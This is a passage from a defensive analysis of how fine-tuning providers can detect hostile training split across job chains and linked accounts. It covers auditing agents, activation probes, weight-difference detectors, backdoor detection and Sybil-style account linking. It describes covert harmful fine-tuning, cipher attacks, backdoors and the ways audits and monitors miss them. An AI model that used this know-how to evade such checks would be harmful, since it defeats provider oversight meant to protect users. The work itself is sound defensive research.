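A provider could compare every new model with the root instead of screening the pooled data. In a log that Fraser and colleagues published from OpenAI's service, training a GPT-4o-mini model took 42 minutes and the safety evaluation afterwards took 13. OpenAI already runs such an evaluation after each job, so it would need only a stored score for the root to make the comparison. The work per job also stays the same however long the chain becomes, whereas rereading the data takes longer each time. Of the options that need little compute, this seems the best default, and SafeAnchor's monitoring works on the same principle. However, it can find only the kinds of harm that the evaluation tests for.

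A cap on the number of jobs in a chain is simpler still. If each job's model may score up to 5% lower on safety than its parent, a limit of three jobs keeps the total loss to about 14%. But the two-job attack that Xie and colleagues demonstrated would fit under that cap, while a company that updates its assistant every month would reach it after three months. Customers could also fit more training under the cap by using more data or more epochs in each job. A cap on the total number of weight updates since the root would be harder to get round. Either cap would harm honest customers less if reaching it led to a review instead of a refusal.

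The third possibility is for the provider to forbid chains and retrain from the root on all the data whenever the customer adds some. The ordinary file check then covers all the fine-tuning data together, including patterns that run across the old files, and the provider has no lineage to reconstruct. The model is also less likely to forget its earlier tasks, which may benefit the customer.

Restarting each job from the root model on all of a customer's accumulated data requires more training. Fraser and colleagues paid $37.95 to tune GPT-4o-mini for five epochs on about 14,600 examples. At that rate, a customer who added a file of that size every month would pay about $455 over a year of chained jobs, or $2,960 if each job restarted from the root. Customers would also have to keep all their old data. Some chains can't be combined into a single job because they follow supervised training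 with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, so the provider would have to repeat those stages in order.

Retraining doesn't make the data safer either. In the rough comparison from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's figures, one large job did about as much harm to Llama-3 as three small ones. Retraining makes more sense as a remedy for a chain that has failed than as a rule for everyone. For instance, the provider could offer the pharmacy one run from the root on all four files, with examples of good refusals mixed in, and then test that model like any other.

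## How reliably can an audit find hostile fine-tuning?

A standard behavioural test puts the same requests to every model, so it can miss a model that misbehaves only when someone asks in a particular way. A reviewer who has read the training data can work out which requests to try. Thousands of jobs are too many for people to review this way, but an AI agent can do it for about a dollar per job.

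### An agent that reads the data and questions the model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an agent the training file of each fine-tuning job and access to the model before and after training. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no extra training for the task. It could use its tools in any order, and it gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a job as hostile if its score reached a chosen threshold.

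The study used 13 models fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's own service. Five were harmless. The other eight reproduced published attacks with training examples that looked innocent individually, and many of these models gave harmful answers only to prompts that followed a pattern from the training data. All eight had got past the service's existing defences. Each model went through 20 audits with each set of tools, and the study covers more than 1,400 audits.

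The 56.2% detection rate given earlier, at a false positive rate of 1%, comes from audits in which the agent had all its tools. The agent detected each of the eight attacks at least once, but did worst when the training file showed no visible sign of its purpose.

| Tools | Caught at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| 330 standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
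| Training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Examples, questions, standard requests | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Examples, questions, file summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Examples, questions, adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Examples, questions, adapted requests, file summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

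Reading the training examples was the most useful single tool, and questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless. Adapted requests are the same 330 harmful requests, which the agent rewrote to follow patterns it had noticed in the file. For the file summary, a cheaper model read all the examples in batches and passed the suspicious ones to the agent. This exposed small amounts of hostile data the agent would otherwise have missed.

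Detection rates in the 1% column are erratic. Adding the file summary to the adapted requests cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding Python raised it to 56.2%. This is probably because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. One or two more high scores for harmless jobs would force the threshold up and lose most of the detections. Detection is steadier in the 5% column, ranging from 57.6% to 60.1% across all the sets that combined examples, questions and harmful requests.

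For the same reason, the 1% figure is uncertain. Even if the 100 audits had been independent, with one false alarm the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. They weren't independent, because they covered only five jobs. A provider with thousands of different customers could see a much higher rate.

An audit with just the examples and questions cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average. With those tools, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of hostile jobs at a 1% false positive rate, slightly less than Sonnet 4's 20.3%. Both models date from the first half of 2025, so a newer auditor may well do better. Egler and colleagues expect that a skilled attacker could mislead the agent, although their own attempts to distract it failed.

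### Harmless jobs with high scores

The harmless job with the highest scores used data that linked protein sequences to diseases. The agent tended to treat the data as false medical information. In one audit, it also found that the tuned model would assess a protein's potential as a weapon, which the original model had refused to do, and it gave the tuned model a 6.

Another job taught a model Kashmiri, a language with little training data. In one audit, the agent found that the model refused dangerous requests in English but tried to answer them in Kashmiri, although the answers were mostly gibberish. A third job trained a model on deliberately insecure code written for teaching, and the model then wrote insecure code for people who hadn't asked for it.

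In each case the agent had found a real weakness. The study counts high scores for these jobs as false positives because the training was not an attack, so its false positive rate includes both the agent's mistakes and its correct reports of accidental damage. A provider could ask for two scores, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how strongly the data suggests intent. A high danger score would be enough on its own to hold a model back, as in the pharmacy example.

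### Probes that read a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) used them to detect one family of attacks, in which a user and a tuned model exchange harmful content in encoded form. Their benchmark, CIFR, contains harmless fine-tuned models and models trained for these attacks, all made from Llama-3.1-70B.

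The detector is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of one layer's activations at the last token of a prompt and turns it into a probability that the prompt is harmful. The researchers trained a single probe on activations from eight tuned models, four harmless and four hostile, so that it would learn signs of harm that different models share.

The probe's accuracy was at least 96.8% on each of 14 test sets, including three with encodings absent from its training data. On the seven hostile sets, OpenAI's moderation model flagged at most 0.2% of the prompts. A separate frontier model did well on most of these sets but got only 45.8% right on one, despite instructions to look for encoded messages.

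The probe classifies prompts, so it is mainly useful for monitoring a model after release. Before release, it could help a provider decide whether to release the model only if someone sent the model the right kind of prompt. The provider also needs to know what kind of attack to expect. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on encoded prompts, and adding a single family of encodings to its training data improved it greatly. Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers trying to evade it.

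The probe has an advantage against divided training because it examines the final model, however many jobs produced it. The hostile models in CIFR had each gone through two stages of training, so the probe has worked after at least a short sequence of training stages. It is unknown whether it would still work after ten more jobs had changed the weights.

### Detecting harm from weight changes

The method from Zhong and Raghunathan described earlier also monitors prompts. For each direction in the weight change, it records the lowest and highest responses to harmless prompts and flags any later prompt whose response falls outside that range. If the latest of n harmless prompts is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new low and a 1/n chance of setting a new high. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers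 has 1,280 directions at the researchers' settings, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take about 256,000 harmless prompts. In practice the rate fell below 1% with far fewer prompts, but a provider would still need to calibrate the method for every tuned model.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, score the job itself, without its data and without running the model. Their method, TRACE, needs reference jobs that the provider trains on purpose: some on harmful answers, some on refusals and some on ordinary tasks. Let μ_C be the average weight change from the harmful references and μ_N the average from the other two kinds. TRACE finds the non-negative amounts of each that best reproduce a customer's weight change,

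ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N,

and the score is the harmful share,

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N).

TRACE's AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in four kinds of test on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It was still 0.995 when only 5% of the training examples were harmful. TRACE could also distinguish jobs whose answers complied with harmful prompts from jobs whose answers refused the same prompts, so a customer who teaches a model to refuse should get a low score. Using four to eight reference jobs of each kind worked nearly as well as using 16.

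On backdoored models, however, the AUC was 0.232, which is worse than guessing. Adding backdoored models to the references raised the AUC to 0.721. Like the probe, TRACE works best on the kinds of harm its makers prepared for.

Other methods have also scored almost perfectly in their developers' tests, then much lower in other people's. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares activations before and after training and reports an AUC of 1.000 with 1% of the data contaminated. Bao and colleagues measured 0.66 to 0.73 for it on their own tests. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports 1.00 for summaries of adapter weights, but only within one training method, and warns that others need separate calibration. A version of that approach scored 0.63 to 0.68 in Bao and colleagues' tests. TRACE's score might fall as much on other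 people's tests.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) has the fairest comparison so far, applying methods based on weights, activations and outputs to the same backdoored models, all made from Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produced a ranked list of words describing what training had changed. The best weight-based method put a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, which showed that two apparent detections were false. No single method withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor. Judging the lists also requires knowing the right word in advance, so the test can compare methods but can't yet be used to pass or fail a customer's job.

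A provider could also get the model to describe its own training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an extra adapter that makes a tuned model report what it has learned. On nine models with covert harmful training, one of its five best guesses was right in 57.8% of runs. But the adapter often reports behaviours a model doesn't have, so it is better for giving auditors leads than for deciding whether to block a job.

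### When hostile jobs are rare

Even an accurate audit produces mostly false alarms if hostile jobs are rare. No provider appears to have published how rare they are, so suppose 100 of every 100,000 jobs are hostile. An audit that matched Egler and colleagues' main result would flag about 56 of those 100 jobs and miss about 44. It would also flag about 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs, so only about 5% of the flagged jobs would be hostile.

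In general, if a share π of jobs is hostile, the audit catches a share d of them and the false positive rate is f, the hostile share of flagged jobs is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

For half the flags to be right at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.056%, or one harmless job in 1,800. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing about 5,300 varied harmless jobs in a row without a false alarm, and the study used five.

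A flag from such an audit is therefore a reason to investigate further, and a provider would need to investigate about 19 flagged jobs to find one hostile job. It could do so by running ten more audits on each flagged job. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of the same job, gave the reports to another agent and let it investigate further before scoring. With only the training examples and questions as tools, this method caught 49.4% of hostile jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

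### Five audits of one chain

Now suppose a customer runs a chain of five jobs and the provider audits each one, comparing it with its parent. If every audit catches a hostile job with probability 0.562 and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the five raises an alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.562)⁵ ≈ 98%.

By the same calculation, a harmless chain of five jobs has a 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% chance of being flagged. Auditing all five jobs instead of one therefore less than doubles the detection rate but makes false alarms almost five times as common. If one chain in 1,000 is hostile, about 2% of flagged chains will be hostile, compared with 5% for single jobs.

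Requiring two alarms before flagging a chain would seem to solve this. If the alarms were independent, the provider would still catch 88% of hostile chains and flag only 0.1% of harmless ones, so nearly half the flagged chains would be hostile.

But the results won't be independent. All five jobs come from the same customer and may rely on the same trick, so an agent that can't recognise it in the first file probably won't in the fifth. The 56.2% is also an average over eight attacks, some much easier to catch than others. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent catches half of all attacks 90% of the time and the other half 22.4% of the time. The average is still 56.2%, but five audits would catch 86% of hostile chains, rather than the 98% expected if the results were independent. If the agent always caught 56.2% of attacks and never caught the rest, the four extra audits would add nothing.

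At a 5% false positive rate, ten pooled audits followed by a final review caught 55.8% of hostile jobs, compared with 40.4% for one audit. The gain is useful but much smaller than ten independent audits should give. Repeating the audit seems to correct erratic scores more than it helps catch attacks the auditor consistently misses.

False alarms are also likely to repeat, because a company that trains five times on similar protein data will probably get five similar scores. This repetition keeps the share of harmless chains with at least one alarm below 4.9%, but requiring two alarms would do little to protect that company from being wrongly flagged.

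Dividing a job may also give the auditor less to find in each part. Egler and colleagues checked that a hostile model's training had worked before including it. In a divided chain, an early job may have changed the model very little, and its file may hold only part of the pattern. The next table shows the effect of lower detection in each job, still assuming independence and a 1% false positive rate per audit.

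| Detection in each job | Detection over five jobs | Hostile share of flagged chains |
|---|---|---|
| 56.2% | 98% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 67% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the agent finds no signal, so it flags hostile and harmless chains at the same rate. Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth.

### Giving the auditor the root and all the data

Egler and colleagues assume that the model is harmless before training, and their agent looks for what the training added. In a chain of jobs, that assumption may fail from the second job onwards. If the model a job starts from already answers harmful requests, the agent will see both models behave alike and may conclude that the latest job added nothing harmful. Similarly, in one of their audits of a hostile model, the agent found that both versions would continue a harmful pattern, treated this as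 an existing weakness in the original, and gave the tuned model a 6, below the threshold of 9.

Giving the agent the root restores the contrast. Introspection adapters provide a little evidence for this. When a behaviour was introduced after Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter, the model reported it 22% or 26% of the time, depending on the behaviour, compared with 8% and 10% when the starting model already had the behaviour. A provider using this method should therefore train the adapter on the root rather than on a customer's earlier model.

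The training files from earlier jobs may matter even more than the root model. The agent got its best results by reading the training data and adapting its requests to what it found. If the clue is in the first file and the agent has only the fifth, it may never make the request that would expose the problem, even though both files affected the model it is testing.

An agent is also more likely to miss suspicious examples when there is more data to read. If 1% of a file is suspicious, an agent that opens 20 random examples has an 18% chance of seeing at least one suspicious example. If the agent spreads those 20 examples across that file and four clean files of the same size, the chance falls to about 4%. Summarizing every file would avoid this, but the work grows with the number of jobs in the chain.

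With TRACE, the provider should compare each model with both its parent and the root of the chain. The weight changes in a chain add up, so if γ_C and γ_N are positive for every job, the fitted amounts add up as well. The score measured from the root is then a weighted average of the jobs' scores, with larger weight changes counting for more. If one job scores 0.8 and nine score 0.1, all with equal weight, the chain scores only 0.17 from the root, and the bad job is visible only in the comparison with its parent. If the harmful data is spread thinly over all ten jobs, each job scores about the same as the whole chain, and the comparison with the root helps by averaging out chance variation. This follows from the formula, but Bao and colleagues did not test it and leave training in several stages to future work.

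Comparing with the root will also raise the scores of honest customers whose harmless jobs have gradually weakened a model's refusals. The agent should therefore still have the latest parent and the order of the files, so it can work out which job weakened the refusals.

If the agent sees the whole chain, a divided attack should look more like the undivided ones in the study. In the best case, one audit of the final model would then catch about 56% of hostile chains at a 1% false positive rate. Five separate audits that each caught 10% would together catch 41% and raise nearly five times as many false alarms. The provider would still have to audit the earlier models before releasing them, but each audit could build on the last.

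No published study appears to have tested this. Egler and colleagues came closest, since they trained two of their eight hostile models in two stages. Their paper lists the original GPT-4.1 as the base for both, so the auditing agent apparently compared them with the root. But the agent's instructions named only one training file per audit, and the study didn't repeat the audits with the parent as the reference.

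The agent's code is public, so the missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could divide each of the 13 jobs into a chain and audit the last model, giving the agent either the root or the parent model for comparison, and either all the files or only the latest. Auditing each chain 20 times under each of the four combinations would take 1,040 audits and cost roughly $1,000 with the simplest tools, plus the cost of the training. The most valuable addition would be a larger and more varied set of harmless chains, because five harmless jobs are too few to estimate well how often honest customers would trigger an alarm.

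## How can a provider tell that several accounts belong together?

Cross-account screening pools evidence from jobs submitted under different accounts. Before an auditor can review all of a customer's jobs together, the provider must work out which accounts the same person or group controls.

### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that without a trusted authority on identity, a member of a computer network practically can't tell whether two others, known to it only through their messages, are really different parties.

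The argument relies on tasks that two parties can do but one can't. Suppose a network gives every newcomer a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve, and accepts only answers that arrive within that minute. A hostile party with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest member can answer for ρ identities, so someone with 50 ordinary computers can pass as 50 members. The network must also test everyone at the same time, because otherwise one computer could solve the puzzles one after another and create an unlimited number of false identities.

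Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If the network accepts anyone whom q members vouch for, a party that already holds q identities can vouch for as many more as it likes. If the honest members don't coordinate the timing of their tests, even a party with the weakest computer can obtain C/q identities, where C is the number of honest members. For example, it could obtain 100 identities in a network with 1,000 honest members that requires ten members to vouch for each newcomer.

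Unlike Douceur's network, a fine-tuning provider decides who may open an account and can demand identification, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it directly. The result does apply to the cheaper checks that a provider might use instead. A sign-up fee is a test of resources that limits a person with a budget F to F/c accounts if each costs c. A phone check at sign-up is like a puzzle that newcomers solve one at a time, so it limits the number of accounts only if the provider records which phones have passed. A reseller that opens accounts for its own customers vouches for them, with q equal to one.

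Even verifying customers' identities leaves gaps. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets exactly one identity. In practice, this takes manual or in-person checks, which are expensive, and the authority that assigns identities must also discover and revoke stolen ones. A provider's customers are also often companies, and one person can legally own several.

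### Identity and payment

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisation verification for some of its most advanced models. A customer had to present a government-issued identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Such a rule slows the creation of accounts but doesn't limit their total number. It also helps link accounts, because a provider that records the document can see which organisations share it.

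Shared payment details can also link accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies, which had used them for distillation, collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Shared payment methods were part of the evidence in one of the three cases. But a parent company, a university department or an agency paying for its clients may also use one card for several accounts, so a provider can't tell from a shared card alone who chose the training data.

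Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories the fraudsters had exploited most. These customers are also the least likely to have a long trading history that a provider could check.

### Networks, devices and timing

Anthropic also compared IP addresses, the technical details attached to each request, and the infrastructure the requests came through. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior staff at one of the companies. Timing also helped link accounts, since one group sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns.

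In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned of such campaigns in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the warning signs they list include round-the-clock use without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts, and sudden changes in identifying details.

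Most of these signs depend on heavy use. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large companies with honest workloads produce some of the same signals, so even heavy use can mislead a provider. A fine-tuning customer may order one job a month, which gives the provider little timing data to compare. Network addresses and device details are more useful in that case, because a single visit can reveal them.

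Their value depends on how many other customers share them. An office, a university or a cloud data centre can put hundreds of unrelated people behind one address. If m of a provider's M accounts share some feature, a reasonable weight for a match on it is

w = log₂(M / m).

A provider can give more weight to a detail that few accounts share, as search engines do with rare words. With 50,000 accounts, an address that three of them use has a weight of about 14, and one that 3,000 use has a weight of about 4. Each extra point means that a match is half as likely to happen by chance.

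Douceur warned that anyone who identifies machines by their internet addresses is relying, perhaps without noticing, on the organisations that allocate those addresses. A change to the addressing system made for unrelated reasons can weaken the check; his example was a privacy feature proposed for IPv6. A provider that gives address matches a lot of weight should therefore keep measuring how often unrelated customers share an address.

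### Shared and similar training data

Fine-tuning gives the provider a kind of evidence that ordinary use doesn't, namely a file that the customer chose and uploaded. If the provider already keeps a hash of every example for its lineage records, it can look for the same hashes in other accounts. For two files with sets of examples A and B, a standard measure of overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

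the number of examples in both files divided by the number in either. Two files of 1,000 examples that share 500 have J = 500/1,500, or about 0.33.

The provider can estimate J without comparing whole files by using a technique called MinHash, which applies k different hash functions to every example in a file and keeps only the smallest value from each function. For any one function, the smallest values of two files agree with probability J, so the share of functions on which they agree estimates J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k). With k = 256, the standard error in the example is about 0.03, and each file is reduced to 256 numbers, whatever its length. To catch lightly edited copies, the provider can hash short overlapping runs of words instead of whole examples.

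Checking for shared examples works well when someone resubmits a rejected file from a second account. It works less well when someone has divided a dataset, because the parts may have no examples in common. The provider would then have to compare subject, format and style, for instance by turning each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how close the two files' averages are. This would link many more accounts, including unrelated ones, such as two insurers that each train a model to sort claims.

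Exact matches can also have innocent explanations. Thousands of customers train on the same public datasets. An agency that builds support assistants for 40 shops will probably reuse its best examples in all 40, and a reseller may give every client the same starter file. The rarity weight above handles public data fairly well, since an example that 3,000 accounts have uploaded counts for little. It doesn't help with the agency, whose examples appear nowhere else. The provider would be right to link those 40 accounts, since they do belong together, but the link isn't a sign of harm.

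### What FoolsGold compared

The idea of finding linked participants through their effect on a model predates commercial chatbot fine-tuning. It comes from federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model. Each device computes an update from its own data and sends only the update to a central server, which averages the updates from all devices.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed how much damage one party can do by posing as several devices. They trained a model to read handwritten digits with ten honest devices, each holding examples of one digit. When two hostile devices joined and labelled ones as sevens, the finished model read 96.2% of ones as sevens.

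Their defence, FoolsGold, relies on a difference in variety. Honest devices hold different data, so their updates point in different directions, while devices that serve one hostile aim keep pushing the model the same way. The server adds up each device's updates Δ over time,

Hᵢ = Σₜ Δᵢ,ₜ,

and measures the angle between every two totals with the cosine similarity

cᵢⱼ = Hᵢ · Hⱼ / (‖Hᵢ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It then gives device i the weight

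αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ cᵢⱼ,

so a device with a near-twin loses almost all its influence. Further steps protect honest devices that happen to resemble a hostile one, rescale the weights so that at least one device keeps its full influence, and push the rest towards zero or one. The server needs no estimate of how many hostile devices there are.

With five hostile devices and ten honest ones, FoolsGold kept the attack's success rate below 1% in tests on digits and faces, even when the honest devices' data overlapped heavily. It also stopped an attack by 990 false devices against ten honest ones, because a larger group gives the server more similar updates to detect. It did worst against a single attacker, whose updates have no close match. In one test on network traffic, it wrongly penalised an honest device for resembling the attacker. Most of the tests compared only the devices' current updates,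 not their past ones.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) later criticised the method's computing and memory requirements. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of devices, and the server has to hold all their updates in memory.

### Comparing separate hosted models

A provider could make the same comparison between fine-tuning jobs from different accounts. For adapters it must compare the products BA and not B and A separately, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the model unchanged. It can do so without ever writing out the full matrices:

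⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = tr((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)).

With the example adapter sizes from the start, both brackets on the right are only 16-by-16 matrices. If a model has 200 such adapted matrices, comparing all pairs among 100,000 jobs would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ multiplications, which one modern data-centre GPU could do in a few hours. The amount of computation that worried FoolsGold's critics is therefore a small obstacle for a company that stores the adapters anyway.

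A bigger obstacle is that a match between hosted jobs is hard to interpret. In federated learning, all the devices start each round from the same weights and work on the same model. Hosted jobs may start from different parents, use different settings and train on unrelated tasks, and none of them affects another customer's model. Two jobs can be compared only if they share a root, and preferably a parent.

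FoolsGold also benefits from honest devices having varied data, which makes nearly identical updates rare. Such updates are common among a provider's customers because many companies want a support assistant or a claims sorter. Bao and colleagues' TRACE, described earlier, suggests that harmful jobs move the weights in recognisably similar directions. But this similarity shows only that two jobs taught similar things, not that the same customer ordered both. The parts of a divided attack might also teach different things, and then their updates would not be nearly identical.

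The penalties also differ. FoolsGold can reduce a device's influence slightly or heavily, and an honest device that loses some influence is hardly affected. A provider that acted on similarity alone would withhold models that people had paid for.

The provider's task is easier in one respect than that of a server in federated learning, where devices compute their own updates and can send anything. A hosted service runs the training itself, so the update always reflects the uploaded data and the chosen settings. But the provider also has the data, and comparing files directly is simpler. Comparing weights is probably useful mainly when the files are no longer available, or when differently worded files have the same effect.

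### Similar use of the finished models

A provider may also be able to link accounts after training, from the prompts their models receive. Anthropic gives the example of a request for expert data analysis that looks ordinary by itself. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability, and the repetition revealed the coordination. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that automates this kind of search by grouping similar conversations from different users.

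Another clue is that accounts change their behavior at the same time. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during one campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. The American agencies describe systems that switch automatically to another access route when a provider blocks one. A provider could look for such switching by checking which accounts become busy just after it suspends others.

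For fine-tuning, this evidence arrives late, because the provider can't compare the prompts models receive until the models are in use. The provider can still withdraw a hosted model at that point. If two accounts' models receive the same unusual prompts, it can also compare their training files more closely, even if the files had seemed only loosely related.

### Five billion pairs

Linking accounts is harder than judging them one by one because n jobs form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. With 100,000 jobs, there are about 5 billion pairs, so a check that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false links.

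If those links were distributed at random, about 9,500 jobs, nearly one in ten, would have at least one. With ten times as many jobs, there would be 500,000 false links. Each link joins two jobs, so jobs would have one false link on average. Around that density, chains of false links begin to join unrelated jobs into very large groups, and a rule that pooled all connected jobs would stop working.

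Suppose the 100,000 jobs include 20 hostile groups of ten jobs each. Each group contains 45 pairs, so there are 900 real links. Even if the check finds all of them, only about 15% of the links it reports will be real.

Requiring a second kind of evidence can remove most false links. If half of the real pairs share it, but only one unrelated pair in 1,000 does, requiring both kinds leaves about 450 real links and 5 false ones. Losing half the real links does little damage, because a group of ten accounts would remain connected about 98% of the time if the losses were random. This is the best reason to collect several modest signals instead of perfecting one.

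The calculation assumes that the two signals are independent for unrelated customers, and often they aren't. Students on the same course use the same university network and upload the same practice file. A single shared dataset can also link many innocent customers at once. If 300 customers train on one public dataset and the provider doesn't discount it, that dataset alone produces 44,850 links, about nine times as many as the random errors. So a provider should measure its false-match rate on real customers it knows to be unrelated, rather than multiply the rates of separate checks.

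The provider can also avoid most of the comparisons by starting from a job that a reviewer has confirmed as hostile. At the same error rate, comparing that job with the other 99,999 gives an expected 0.1 false links. Investigators at OpenAI seem to have worked roughly this way in July 2026. They first noticed a suspicious pattern in requests from some 4,000 users, then found related activity across more than 15,000. But if every part of a divided attack looks harmless, the provider may never have a confirmed hostile job to start from.

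### Safety identifiers

OpenAI's public tools for tracing people mostly tell apart the many users behind one customer, rather than link accounts that belong together. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each user, to its requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and suggests hashing the username or email address so that OpenAI receives no personal details. Identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's programming interfaces, so the developer has to send the same one again.

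According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. If the organisation's requests include identifiers for individual users, OpenAI can block only the user responsible. It asks developers to have controls that stop blocked users from opening a new account.

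That advice leaves the developer to solve the Sybil problem by recognising a returning person from whatever evidence the app collects. OpenAI suggests requiring users to log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account, and says that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further.

None of this links fine-tuning jobs across customers, because apps send the identifier with a prompt to a model, whereas an organisation orders a job. In principle, two apps that hashed the same email address in the same way would send OpenAI the same identifier, which would connect one person's activity in both. OpenAI doesn't describe using identifiers this way, and many developers will have hashed an internal user number that doesn't identify the person in other apps.

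OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning to new organisations helps more here, whatever its purpose, because only accounts that already have a history with OpenAI can still fine-tune. The remaining risk is closer to the survey's point about stolen identities, because someone other than the organisation that opened an old account can gain control of it.

### Campaigns through thousands of accounts

The distillation campaigns of 2026 are the best public evidence that people run large networks of accounts at AI companies, and that the companies find some of them. Besides the three campaigns it reported in February, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. ThePrint reported a separate count for Alibaba from May to July, which overlaps with the first period, so the two shouldn't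 be added together. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covers the campaign OpenAI discovered in July and a ten-day episode in which, according to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed its own customers' requests to Claude.

| Reported by | Attributed to | Accounts or users | Requests or exchanges | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | 24,000 | 16 million | 670 |
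| Anthropic, April to June | Alibaba | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 1,150 |
| Anthropic, May to July | Alibaba | 3,500 | 151 million | 43,000 |
| Anthropic, ten days | Moonshot | 5,380 | 300,000 | 56 |
| OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | partly Moonshot | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

The last row is the most encouraging for linking fine-tuning jobs, because distinctive content can apparently make up for low volume. There were only four requests per user, but they followed an unusual pattern, which was enough to connect them.

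The other rows offer limited encouragement, because those campaigns needed thousands of accounts to collect as much text as possible. A divided fine-tuning attack might need two accounts or ten, each with a single job, which would leave an investigator few coincidences to notice. The reports also cover only the networks that the companies found, so nobody can work out from them what share went undetected. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026.

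Investigations can also be slow. OpenAI saw the first activity on 1 July and had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July, but a fine-tuning job and its safety test can finish within an hour. An investigation that took as long as OpenAI's would find most linked jobs only after the models had gone into use, and its main benefit would be letting the provider withdraw them.

A provider may also know that accounts belong together without knowing who runs them. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the operators were a single actor, and attributed only a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company published no technical evidence for that attribution. China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected the American agencies' accusations. Screening often doesn't require settling who is responsible,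 because the provider can pool the jobs from a linked group without identifying the operator.

A provider that links accounts to one operator still can't assume that all their users have the same aim. Anthropic found one proxy service, which resells access to Claude, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with unrelated customers' requests mixed in with the distillation traffic.

### Sharing between companies

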